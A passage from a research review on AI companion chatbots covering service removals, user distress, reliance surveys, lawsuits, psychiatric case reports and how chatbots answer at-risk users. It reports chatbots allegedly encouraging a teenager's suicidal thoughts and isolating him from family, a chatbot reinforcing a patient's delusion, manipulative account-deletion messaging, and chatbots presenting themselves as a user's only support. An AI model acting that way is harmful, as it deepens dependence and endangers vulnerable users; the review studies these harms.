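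Wu collected 61,846 #keep4o posts in 38 languages, covering both removals. Posting peaked around the February retirement, even though users had two weeks' notice. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% cited trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship, and 28% said nothing else was an adequate replacement. Wu used an AI model, GPT-4o mini, to classify the posts and had only partially checked its reliability.

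The people still using GPT-4o in February included those who had campaigned hardest to get it back in August, so they were probably more attached to it than the average user six months earlier. Notice also gave them time to organise before the deadline. The protests therefore don't show that notice made matters worse, especially since counts of protest posts measure anger better than they measure harm.

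Users called the newer models "cold" and "robotic", but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical assessment of successive GPT models, disputes that they were less empathetic. If it is right, an equally warm replacement would not be enough for people who had lost a particular companion. The paper also cites a researcher who saw the campaign as a warning, because a model that responds closely to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its removal.

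Even without a change of model, companions on GPT-4o had not always been stable. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, found that 22% of the discussions about models concerned changes in a companion's personality while the model's version stayed the same.

### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors

Character.AI lets people talk to millions of characters that other users have created. On 29 October 2025, after lawsuits over the suicides of young users, it announced that under-18s would lose open-ended chat. It first limited them to two hours a day, then lowered the limit to zero by 25 November. The binding limit served as a taper, though a far faster one than the CDC's example for opioids.

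The company said that fewer than 10% of its users were under 18, based on the ages they had given. But Blake, Carter and Velloso (2026), in *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*, studied 4,172 members of Character.AI's official Discord community before the ban and found that half of the most engaged were between 13 and 17. They used the characters to calm themselves, invent stories and try out identities. A ban on a small share of accounts could therefore affect a large share of the most engaged users.

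Researchers have described how users respond to these changes but have barely measured it. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts that seemed to concern teenagers. Some users described age restrictions as the loss of a way to cope and asked for time to adjust. People felt guilt or grief over a companion even when they knew it was artificial. The researchers inferred age from clues such as mentions of parents and exams, so some of the people posting may have been adults.

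*“Death” of a Chatbot* quotes users who called the ban on under-18s "absolute hell", but found little discussion of safety measures for minors overall. This is weak evidence that teenagers coped well, because anyone who complained publicly about the ban also revealed that they were under 18. Those still getting round it had good reason to say nothing.

The age limit made a much better study possible, because 17-year-olds lost access while 18-year-olds, who are otherwise very similar, kept it. Surveys of both groups before and after November 2025 could have shown whether the ban affected sleep, loneliness, self-harm or time with friends, but none of these studies compared the two groups.

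### Companion features in China

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent suspended the companion features of their chatbots Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao before China's rules on emotional AI took effect on 15 July 2026. The three are among China's largest technology companies, so the suspensions could have affected far more people than Replika's change did.

The effects on those users are unknown. Do and colleagues' list ends in May 2026, and their measurements come from Reddit, which China blocks. China's rules still allow companions for adults, but a company may decide that removing the feature is cheaper or safer than complying. A law intended to make companions safer can then effectively ban them for adults who use the largest services, and may send some of those adults to smaller ones.

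### Distress in the first two weeks

Do and colleagues pooled 19 of their 30 events. They collected 7.1 million posts and comments from 44 Reddit communities devoted to the affected products, from 90 days before each event to 14 days after. Software checked each post or comment for signs of anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness or suicidal thinking, and scored its emotional tone. They then compared the days after each event with the earlier trend, using three unrelated Reddit communities to account for changes in general mood.

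On average, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10% when the event began. The odds rose by 6% for stress and 11.5% for suicidal language. These increases are relative, so if 1% of posts had contained suicidal language beforehand, an 11.5% rise in the odds would bring the share to about 1.1%. The estimate for suicidal language is uncertain, and its range includes a small decrease.

The effects varied with the kind of change. Some events removed something users needed to continue the relationship, such as a particular model or the ability to talk romantically. Others made the relationship less convenient or lowered its quality, but users could still continue it. The rise in the odds of suicidal language was 46% larger for the first group than for the second, and the rise for loneliness was 35% larger. All five events that restricted what users could discuss fell into the first group,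 so an app can stay online and still upset its users about as much as a closure would.

These numbers have several limitations. The researchers generally included an event only if users had reacted badly to it, so they would have missed changes that nobody minded. The mix of people posting also changes when a company does something unpopular. If distressed users post more often and contented ones say nothing, the share of distressed posts rises even if nobody feels worse. The software also looked for words and phrases typical of communities such as r/SuicideWatch, so it might have wrongly flagged a post about a companion's "death" as a sign that the author was thinking of suicide.

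### Grief, lasting injury and benefit

It is well established that many users grieve. Researchers have found grief after companies removed a feature, replaced a model or closed, using surveys, close reading and software. When Soulmate shut down, Jaime Banks collected written answers from 58 users for *Deletion, departure, death* (2024). Many described the loss as a death, and some meant it literally.

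There is little evidence either way about whether users suffered lasting injury. None of these studies followed the same people for months or checked medical records. The data from Do and colleagues stop after two weeks, and some of the distress was already fading by then. After events that broke the relationship, for example, the odds of anxious language fell by about 2.5% a day relative to other events. People may have been recovering, or the unhappiest may have left the forum. Depression instead became slightly more common each day where companies had given poor notice, but that result could be due to chance.

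Suicides are too rare for any of these methods to detect a change. Reports of suicidal posts are a good reason to offer help when a service closes, but they do not show that a closure caused a death. AI companion companies have records of who lost access and when, much like the pharmacy records used in the opioid studies, but nobody has linked the companies' records to health data.

Being cut off from a chatbot could also help some people, but these studies would probably miss it. Someone who began sleeping better or seeing more of their friends afterwards would have little reason to visit a forum about the app. Loneliness fell slightly in the trial of a two-week break from AI, but most participants used AI mainly for work. Some users in *“Death” of a Chatbot* described leaving a companion as a recovery. One had realized through conversations with it that she was transgender, and left to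 live more fully offline. These users chose to leave, so their experience is a poor guide to what happens when a company cuts people off.

### Where users went next

The earlier worked example depended on *s*, the share of users who switch to another service, and *m*, how harmful that service is compared with the original. The studies of AI companions show that some users switch, but not how many.

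*Technically Love* (2026) sorted Reddit posts about AI romance into topics. One topic, on feature limits and moving between platforms, appeared in ten communities, including ReplikaRefuge. Another, on alternative apps, appeared in eight. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) found Character.AI users discussing tools that other users had built to help people move between platforms. Many of Banks's participants tried to recreate their Soulmate companion elsewhere.

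Moving to another app can expose people to new risks. One user in *Technically Love* reported that the first character they met on Chai, another companion app, claimed to be a paedophile. This single anecdote illustrates how *m* could exceed 1. Some people who left Replika in early 2023 moved to Soulmate, then lost that companion too when the app closed a few months later.

GPT-4o's users seem to have been less willing to leave. Only 2.3% of the posts Wu could classify were mainly about alternatives, and Lai found few accounts of moving. Lai suggests that many users believed their companion existed only within that model, so recreating it elsewhere made no sense to them. But a hashtag for keeping GPT-4o would attract people who wanted to stay more than those who had already switched to another company's chatbot.

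### Displacement after other online bans

Better measurements exist for restrictions on pornography. Several American states now require pornographic websites to check visitors' ages, and Pornhub, the largest, has blocked visitors from most of those states instead of checking. David Lang and colleagues, in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025), compared internet searches in states with these laws to searches in a weighted mix of other states. Searches for Pornhub fell 51%. Searches for a large rival that ignored the laws rose 48%, and searches for VPNs, which can hide a user's location, rose 24%.

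Something similar happened in Britain when its age checks began in July 2025. The web analytics company Similarweb estimated that British visits to Pornhub fell by 47% in about two weeks, while VPN apps rose to the top of the download charts. Some of the missing visitors were probably still using the site through VPNs that made them appear to be abroad.

These figures don't measure how many children stopped watching. Most of the people searching were presumably adults, who may have avoided the checks to protect their privacy. The checks might keep out a 13-year-old who had come across pornography by accident, even if an adult can get round them in a minute. But the figures do show that a law can push users towards the companies least willing to obey it.

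Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s took effect on 10 December 2025. By mid-January 2026, platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, according to the country's online safety regulator. Australia has only about 2.5 million children aged 8 to 15, so many of them must have had several accounts. Downloads of smaller apps jumped when the ban started, but the regulator said it had not seen a matching rise in their use. The count of closed accounts does not measure how many children opened new ones with a false age, and a few weeks is too short a time to judge the ban.

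A social network is useless to a teenager whose friends are not on it, which may explain why the smaller apps struggled to keep their new users. A companion chatbot is useful even if nobody else uses it, so a ban on companions may resemble the pornography laws more closely, with a high *s*. The history people have built up with one companion could still keep them from switching, because a new app lacks it. People who were only curious can switch easily, but those who are deeply attached may find no substitute acceptable. They might be less exposed to worse services but suffer more from the loss.

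In November 2019, China imposed a partial ban on online gaming by minors, limiting them to 90 minutes on most days. David Zendle and colleagues examined more than seven billion hours of play and found no credible fall in the share of accounts with heavy play (*No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry*, 2023). But their data did not identify minors, so the much larger number of adults could have hidden a fall among children.

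China then tightened the limit in 2021, to an hour a day on Fridays, weekends and holidays. Tencent, its largest games company, reported that minors accounted for 0.7% of the time people spent on its games in China that September, down from 6.4% a year earlier. The limit was binding and backed by identity checks, but a child playing on a grandparent's account counts as an adult in Tencent's figures. The fall therefore includes both children who stopped playing and children who borrowed an adult's identity.

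South Korea barred under-16s from online computer games between midnight and 6 a.m. from 2011. *Effect of the Online Game Shutdown Policy on Internet Use, Internet Addiction, and Sleeping Hours in Korean Adolescents* (Choi et al., 2018) found no meaningful lasting reduction in the time teenagers spent online. The law did not cover most games on phones, which were becoming popular, and some children logged in with their parents' identity numbers. The government abolished the law at the start of 2022. A rule that covers dedicated companion apps but not general-purpose chatbots would leave a similar gap.

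### Proposals for gentler endings

Companies that remove AI companions may be able to make the removal less painful for users. The usual proposals are to give notice, let users keep their conversations, provide a proper goodbye and phase the service out.

Notice is the only one of these that researchers have tested in an experiment. In *No Time to Say Goodbye*, Kim and colleagues (2026) ended people's conversations with an immersive AI either suddenly or after a warning. According to Do and colleagues, the warning reduced feelings of loss, particularly among people who were more attached. This is encouraging, but losing a character in an experiment is a much smaller loss than losing a partner of two years. In Do and colleagues' own data, poor notice made no clear difference to the immediate reaction.

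Practical help looked more promising. The initial rise in the odds of lonely language was 49% larger when companies offered no help than when they offered some, and the rise for depression was 8% larger. Inflection, for instance, let users of its chatbot Pi export their conversations. Embodied, the maker of a children's robot called Moxie, released software intended to keep the robot's basic functions working after the company ran out of money. Only eight of the 30 events included any help. The researchers grouped refunds, exports, farewells and mental health resources together, so the result cannot show which kind works. Companies that offered help may also have treated their users better in other ways, which could explain some of the difference.

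*“Death” of a Chatbot* goes furthest in designing an ending. It proposes a companion in the form of a cloud, so that users expect from the start that it will one day disappear. When someone makes social progress, such as contacting a friend despite feeling anxious, the app would suggest ending the relationship with the companion. It would then review what the person had learned and encourage them to write to someone they know. The paper also recommends running old and new models side by side during a change, and letting a companion talk about its coming end. It does not test any of these designs, and it acknowledges that some users have no human relationships to move on to.

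An analysis of about 800 posts suggests that people who end the relationship with an AI companion themselves find the ending easier to accept. This supports giving users some control over the timing of a shutdown, for example by letting them choose their last day within a three-month period. The evidence is weak, though, because people who choose to leave are often ready to.

OpenAI phased out GPT-4o slowly, almost by accident, because paying users kept access for six months after the company first removed it. Users still protested in February. They had won the model back by campaigning and had reason to hope they could do it again, so many may not have spent those months preparing to lose it.

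Lai recommends archives, continued access to old models and ways of carrying a companion over to a new one, but these can also feed users' hopes of getting a lost companion back. *“Death” of a Chatbot* found that people who thought their loss was reversible often became stuck in repeated attempts to undo it. One user kept loading saved conversations and letters into new systems, knowing that the companion would "glitch, and die again". An archive might therefore comfort some users but keep others from moving on. A company closing a service could test this by offering a randomly chosen half of its users their archives immediately and the rest theirs three months later, and asking both groups in the meantime how they were coping.

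## Surveys, usage records and case reports on reliance on AI

Company records and surveys are better evidence of how many people rely on chatbots than the protests over Replika and GPT-4o, which cannot show the number. But the records and surveys measure very different things, from a single request for advice to an attachment that crowds out other relationships.

### How many people rely on a chatbot

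OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) is the source of the best-known figure. It estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so the technology newsletter Platformer put the number of such users at 1.2 million.

To produce the estimate, OpenAI wrote a detailed guide to worrying conversations, had outside experts review its definitions, and used a system to flag conversations that matched the guide. Conversations are meant to count if they show signs such as an exclusive attachment that comes at the expense of the user's relationships, well-being or obligations, but not if the user just enjoys chatting with ChatGPT. Many people who regularly turn to ChatGPT for comfort would not meet that description, so emotional reliance is probably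 much more common than 0.15%.

Rare conditions are hard to count because a few false alarms can outnumber the real cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 12 in every 10,000 users are worryingly attached to AI. A detection system that catches 10 of them and wrongly flags five other users would report 15 cases, or 0.15%, and a third of those would be false alarms. If it wrongly flagged 20 instead of five, the reported rate would double even though the users had not changed.

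OpenAI acknowledges this problem and expects its figures to change as its methods do. The estimate could also have missed people, since a neglected friend or a missed class appears in a conversation only if the user mentions it. Outside researchers cannot check the estimate without the company's records. The user total includes people who ask ChatGPT for one recipe a week, so the rate among people who talk to it every night must be higher.

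OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users but no new rate of attachment. At the earlier rate, that would be about 1.35 million people, though GPT-4o's retirement two weeks before the update may have changed the rate.

Surveys find far more people who have used AI for emotional help at least once. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites a nationally representative American survey in which about a quarter of AI users had done this. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports a higher figure from a study that also counted advice on coping and other help with mental health. Among users in severe psychological distress, the figure was almost half.

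Counting conversations gives different results again. Shi and colleagues put emotional support at about 3% of interactions with ChatGPT and Claude, based on the companies' reports. *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a document that an OpenAI employee gave to The New York Times. Nearly half of the chats seeking life advice concerned relationships and other interpersonal problems, but people who seek such advice, for example on a dating profile, may not be emotionally reliant on AI.

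| What the source counted | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT users with possible signs of heightened attachment, in one week | 0.15% | OpenAI |
| Interactions with ChatGPT and Claude that involve emotional support | About 3% | Shi and colleagues |
| ChatGPT conversations that seek life advice | About 15% | Faisal |
| American AI users who have turned to AI for emotional support | About 25% | Shi and colleagues |
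| Adult users of generative AI who have sought help with mental health | Nearly a third | Gawel |

None of these figures measures how many people would be hurt by cutting off access. The figure in the top row is probably too low, because people can grieve for a chatbot without having neglected their friends for it, and those in the bottom two rows are certainly too high. The 4% of British adults in Kirk and colleagues' sample who used AI daily for company or emotional support may be a better guide, though some of them could presumably stop without much trouble.

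Shi and colleagues argue that many people come to rely on AI by accident. For example, someone might ask for help with a tense email, complain about a colleague along the way, and find the reply comforting. If reliance often starts this way, the earlier objection to rules that cover only companion apps is stronger.

### Does loneliness lead to use, or use to loneliness?

The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* describes a survey of more than 4,000 ChatGPT users by OpenAI and MIT, and the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes.

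If chatbots make people lonely, limiting chatbot use should reduce harm. But if lonely people seek out chatbots, the same limit could take away a comfort without making them less lonely. Both could be true, with each making the other worse.

Yutong Zhang and colleagues at Stanford surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI, 244 of whom donated their chat transcripts. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), heavier use initially appeared to be associated with higher well-being. But among people with few friends and relatives to confide in, intense use was associated with lower well-being, especially if they used the chatbot mainly for companionship. People who were more willing to tell it sensitive things also tended to have lower well-being.

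Diyi Yang, who leads the laboratory, said that in many cases people "actually feel more lonely engaging with AI". The survey cannot establish that AI use made people lonelier, because it measured use and well-being at the same time. Someone with few friends who has had a bad month already has more reason to use Character.AI and more painful things to tell it.

The transcripts suggest another problem with surveys, which is that asking users why they use a chatbot will undercount those who rely on it. Just under 12% of users named companionship as their main reason for using Character.AI, but slightly over half described a chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Users sought emotional or social support in more than 80% of the donated sessions, although people who donate transcripts may not be typical.

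Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, collected Reddit posts by 3,451 Replika users from the year before and the year after each first wrote in a Replika forum. They compared the changes with those in people who had posted about other chatbots, voice assistants or neither, matched on posting frequency, word use and earlier signs of distress. After joining the forums, Replika users showed larger increases in language associated with loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. They also wrote more about grief and about other people.

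Matching can make two groups look alike in the past, but it doesn't show why someone sought a companion in a particular month. A divorce could lead someone to Replika and also make their posts more negative for the following year. The starting date is also uncertain, because people may use an app for months before writing about it. The researchers found users through forum posts made from January 2023 onwards, a month before Replika removed erotic role-play. Some people may have joined the forum to complain about that change, and their grief could result from losing the companion rather than having it.

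Yuan and colleagues also interviewed 18 users of AI companions, who described feeling validated and practising social skills, but also becoming too reliant and withdrawing from people. This makes an average effect hard to interpret, since it may combine people helped by a companion with people harmed by one.

Surveying the same people repeatedly better shows whether changes in chatbot use or in loneliness come first. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that 2,149 people answered at least one survey and that 26% to 30% of them used chatbots socially in any given period. The researchers' broad definition of social use included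 asking for advice on life decisions.

In surveys taken four months apart, people who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more by the next survey, and those who used chatbots more tended to feel more isolated by the next survey. But the second result depended on a single question about isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not predict a significant loss of connection.

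The evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is therefore stronger than the evidence that chatbots make them lonelier. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution about drawing strong conclusions. Fewer than half the participants completed all four surveys. The researchers accounted for events such as break-ups and house moves, but slowly worsening depression could still have increased chatbot use first and isolation later.

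If chatbots do increase loneliness, the typical effect is probably small. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn says she would expect "relatively subtle" changes and that nobody yet knows whether chatbots help or harm severely lonely people. Most of the randomised trials found little change in loneliness over several weeks, which is also consistent with a small average effect.

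One trial result suggests that AI use can change people's habits. Shi and colleagues report that, in Fang and colleagues' trial, participants assigned to discuss personal topics showed a 10.3% fall in their preference for talking to a human about personal issues and an 11.6% rise in their preference for AI. Preferences changed little among those assigned impersonal topics. The researchers assigned the topics at random, so existing loneliness is unlikely to explain the difference. But they measured what people said they would prefer, and the trial found no significant effect of topic on how much time people spent with others.

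### What users say about quitting

Forum posts at least describe what dependence is like. In *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2026) studied 318 posts about Character.AI by people who gave their age as 13 to 17, all written before the company banned open-ended chat for minors. Many of the teenagers first used the app to look for support or make up stories. Some later described losing sleep, falling behind at school and returning to the app after trying to quit.

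The researchers found the posts by searching for words such as "addict", "quit" and "unhealthy", so they were likely to find distress. Some critics doubt that chatbot addiction exists as a disorder, because few studies show that it impairs people's lives. Some teenagers described such impairment in their posts, which partly answers the critics, but nobody examined the teenagers to confirm it.

These teenagers left or cut down because they recognised the harm, became more involved in life offline, or grew frustrated with new restrictions on the platform. The last reason is modest evidence for prohibition, because making the product worse made it easier for at least some users to leave. Many also wanted healthier habits, which suggests that a service offering only complete abstinence would not suit them all.

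Cutting down alone is hard because users who delete the app can reinstall it at any time. Self-imposed limits have the same weakness as the voluntary deposit limits in the gambling trials. Some users have turned to one another, for instance in the Reddit forum r/Character_AI_Recovery. Such groups show a demand for help, but nobody has tested whether joining one works.

The best way to quit compulsive chatbot use may depend on what the person gets from the chatbot. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, analysed 334 Reddit entries about such use. Some people were absorbed in role-play, others treated the chatbot as a friend or partner, and others could not stop asking it questions. Replacing the chatbot with another activity seemed most promising for the role-players. This result is tentative because it rests on people's own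 impressions, but it is plausible that a new hobby would replace role-play more easily than it would replace a partner.

Companies can make it harder for people to leave their AI products. Shen and colleagues quote the message that Character.AI showed people who tried to delete their accounts in 2025, warning that they would lose "the love that we shared". Removing such a message would be a simple form of harm reduction with no downside for users.

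A rule that removed only romantic AI companions could leave some damaging relationships in place. In *Frictionless Love*, romantic companions were often associated with strong attachment, but signs of disruption to daily life were more common with companions acting as a coach (25%) or guardian (19%). Researchers inferred these signs from the text of posts, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

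Parents see only part of teenagers' reliance on AI. *What Parents Can See* (Berkane, Bischops and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,489 posts from general forums for teenagers with 139 from forums for parents. Attachment and dependence was the risk teenagers raised most, in 19% of their posts, and parents raised it about as often (16%). Parents mentioned sexual content far more often than teenagers did (47% of posts, compared with 6%). Teenagers mentioned emotional support as a benefit in 27% of posts, and parents in only 5%.

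Berkane and colleagues suggest that parents notice late nights and explicit messages but may miss a child complaining to a chatbot about a friend, because it looks like any other conversation. Parents mostly described restricting or supervising use, and hardly any described using a chatbot with their child. A parent who blocks the app because of its sexual content may therefore not realise that the child also used it for comfort.

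### The deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine

Lawsuits contain the most detailed accounts of how reliance on a chatbot may end in death, but a complaint gives only one side. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a character on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, alleging that the chatbot had drawn him into an emotional and sexualised relationship and had failed to respond properly when he wrote about suicide. Character.AI and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026, but the settlement does not establish whether the chatbot caused his death.

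Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Shi and colleagues quote his family's testimony to the US Senate that the chatbot claimed to know him more fully than his brother did and told him it was "still your friend". His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and kept him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that he had been at risk before he used ChatGPT and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

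Both accounts of the conversations could be accurate, since a chatbot can recommend a crisis line many times and still present itself as the only one who understands the user. The court can establish what the chatbot wrote if it sees all the transcripts and not just the passages each side selects, but it cannot determine from them what Adam would have done without the chatbot.

Many more families and officials have since made similar claims. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts 13 complaints filed over two days in October 2026, eight of them by state attorneys general. The states allege that OpenAI misled the public about safety and used flattery and imitated human emotion to make users dependent. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the private plaintiffs, announced a suit over the death of a 15-year-old. California's courts have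 combined many of the earlier cases. OpenAI has asked people to reserve judgment, arguing that initial filings often leave out relevant circumstances.

The number of lawsuits doesn't show how often chatbots cause deaths, partly because publicity about one case leads other families to search phones they might never have opened, and lawyers look for clients with similar stories. It also doesn't show how many users would have died without the chatbot. The World Health Organization puts the global suicide rate at about nine per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, about 80,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. If it changed the rate by 1%, there would be about 800 more or 800 fewer deaths a year, and lawsuits could not show which.

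Accounts of benefit have the opposite bias. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples et al., 2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, 30 of whom said that the chatbot had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The survey could not include anyone who had died, and the students may be wrong about what helped them. But both supporters and opponents of a ban should count such people as well as Setzer and Raine.

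Individual cases are more useful for showing how a product fails. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that the company's systems sometimes did not behave as intended in sensitive situations, and lists safeguards in long conversations among the areas needing improvement. The Setzer and Raine cases involved months of contact, as did the case of Sam Nelson, who asked ChatGPT about drugs. A company can fix such a failure without knowing how common it is, but a government deciding whether to ban the product needs some idea of its frequency, because a ban also affects the users for whom the product works.

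### Psychiatric reports of delusions

Doctors have also described patients whose delusions developed during long conversations with a chatbot. Psychiatric case reports come from clinicians who examined the patient and, unlike plaintiffs in a lawsuit, are not seeking damages.

*"You're Not Crazy"* (Pierre et al., 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. Her doctors read the conversations and found that the chatbot had encouraged the belief and told her she was not crazy. She had also slept very little and was taking prescribed stimulants, either of which can contribute to psychosis. Her delusions went away after she was treated in hospital with antipsychotics.

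Her symptoms returned three months later. When a symptom disappears without a drug and comes back with it, doctors have some reason to blame the drug. But this patient had stopped her antipsychotic medication and restarted the stimulants while still using chatbots heavily. The report establishes that a chatbot reinforced a delusion, but it cannot show that she would have stayed well without using chatbots.

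Journalists have also collected ChatGPT users' accounts of their own delusions, including in CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*. These accounts may show the same kind of failure, but readers usually cannot tell what a doctor would have concluded or whether the person had been ill before.

OpenAI's usage data also do not show how often chatbots cause or worsen psychosis or mania. In its 2025 analysis, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of these conditions, or about 560,000 people by Platformer's calculation. That figure would include people whose symptoms were unrelated to their chatbot use. To estimate the effect of chatbots, researchers would need a cohort study of users and similar non-users.

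## Evidence on how a chatbot should answer a user at risk

### From flat refusal to full compliance

When a user mentions suicide or asks about mixing drugs, a chatbot can do more than refuse or comply. The table shows four kinds of answer for three users.

| Answer | Lonely user who wants company every night | User who mentions suicide | User who asks about mixing two drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | Declines to talk about feelings | Declines to discuss the subject | Says it cannot help |
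| Refusal with a referral | Declines and suggests friends or a therapist | Declines and gives a crisis line | Declines and suggests a doctor |
| Limited help with warnings and a referral | Keeps talking, asks about people in the user's life and encourages contact with them | Asks whether the user is safe, keeps talking and helps them reach someone, but gives no information on methods | Explains the danger, the signs of an overdose and when to call an ambulance, but does not say how much to take |
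| Full compliance | Plays a devoted partner for as long as the user likes | Gives whatever information the user requests | Suggests amounts and timing |

Under a harm reduction approach, a chatbot gives a user at risk limited help. It can refuse to discuss suicide methods and still keep talking with the user. Complying with every request does not make the user any safer.

This scheme fits lonely users least well, because the risk to them often builds up over months of conversations that would each look harmless to a reviewer.

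### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI moved towards limited help when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. Earlier safety training had mostly taught models to comply or refuse, depending on how dangerous a request looked. OpenAI's new method, "safe completions", rewards the most helpful answer that stays within the company's safety rules. A model may answer part of a question and explain why it has left out the rest. In *IatroBench*, Gringras (2026) sees the change as a sign that OpenAI recognises the harms of rigid refusal.

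OpenAI also changed how ChatGPT responds to people who treat it as a primary source of emotional support. Since October 2025, it has been expected to encourage them to contact people offline and seek professional help, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk*. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* adds that models should respect users' real-world relationships, and that the company will test future models for emotional reliance as well as for suicide and self-harm.

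The Decoder reported that OpenAI's updated model followed the company's rules in 91% of test answers about suicide, up from 77%, and in 97% of those about emotional dependence, up from 50%. Clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable answers on suicide and self-harm from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, and 42% fewer on emotional reliance, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI strengthens ChatGPT mental health guardrails*. These results show that the answers moved closer to what OpenAI and its advisers wanted, but not that the users who received them were safer.

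OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules, lists preventing serious harm to users and protecting the company from legal and reputational harm as separate goals. These goals can conflict. For example, repeating a hotline number may protect the company even when the user has already said they will not call. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents the document as a public reference that outsiders can use to criticise the company's approach.

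In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, including harm minimisation, human agency and care, and retired much of its detailed style guidance. It reasoned that more capable models need to use judgement when their instructions don't cover a case. The change allows limited help in situations nobody foresaw, but outsiders may find it harder to tell whether a particular answer broke a rule.

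Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, lets Claude support people who rely on it emotionally, while showing that it cares about their having other good sources of support. The constitution accepts such reliance if the person would endorse it on reflection. That test makes sense for a widower who enjoys an evening chat, but it is harder to apply to someone who defends their use at night and regrets it the next morning. When someone's life is at risk, Claude must offer basic safety information or point to emergency services, even if the business deploying it has restricted what it may discuss.

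### When a user turns down help

Almost every chatbot now begins by recommending outside help to a user at risk, as California has required of companion chatbots since January 2026. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 chatbots in 2,550 scripted conversations that each opened with a disclosure of suicidal thoughts. The chatbots referred the user to a crisis line, a clinician or a trusted person in every conversation, and did so in the first reply in 99.7% of them.

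The scripted user then declined outside help up to ten times, with lines such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you". Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending it after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash usually continued through all ten. For each of the five chatbots tested, the newer version stopped sooner than the older one.

A chatbot that stops repeating a referral sooner does not necessarily respond worse. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept repeating its referral but asked about the user's safety in fewer than 1% of replies after the user changed the subject. The four Claude models rarely repeated the referral but asked about safety in nearly every reply while the user was declining help. However, chatbots that dropped the referral early were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support, which could deepen emotional reliance.

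Only 2% of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help included a question about what was stopping the user from seeking it. Without asking, a chatbot cannot tell whether a user is unable to afford a therapist or afraid that a crisis line will call the police, and those problems require different advice.

No real person was at risk in these conversations, so they cannot show which approach would have led someone to call for help. Nepal and colleagues also tested the models without the extra instructions and filters that consumer apps may add. They consider it an open question how persistent a chatbot should be.

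### Spotting a crisis and giving advice

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* found that OpenAI's newer models were better at detecting crises but less cautious with advice. It compared three models in 210 scripted conversations about mental health and companionship. On a ten-point scale, the crisis detection score rose from 8.4 for GPT-4o to 9.2 for GPT-5-mini, a small model in the GPT-5 family, while the advice safety score fell from 9.7 to 9.3.

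Some replies scored much worse than the averages. When a scripted 17-year-old disclosed self-harm, GPT-4o's score for crisis detection dropped to 3.6 in its second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. GPT-4o caught up later in such conversations, once the script had made the crisis explicit, but a real teenager might have stopped talking by then.

The lower score for advice is harder to interpret, because models lose points for giving advice that the scoring guide reserves for professionals. In a scenario about panic attacks, GPT-5-mini scored about two points lower than GPT-4o on advice. It could have lost some of those points for offering help that a harm reduction worker would welcome. An automated tool from the lead researcher's own company produced all the scores, and no clinicians scored the same answers as a check.

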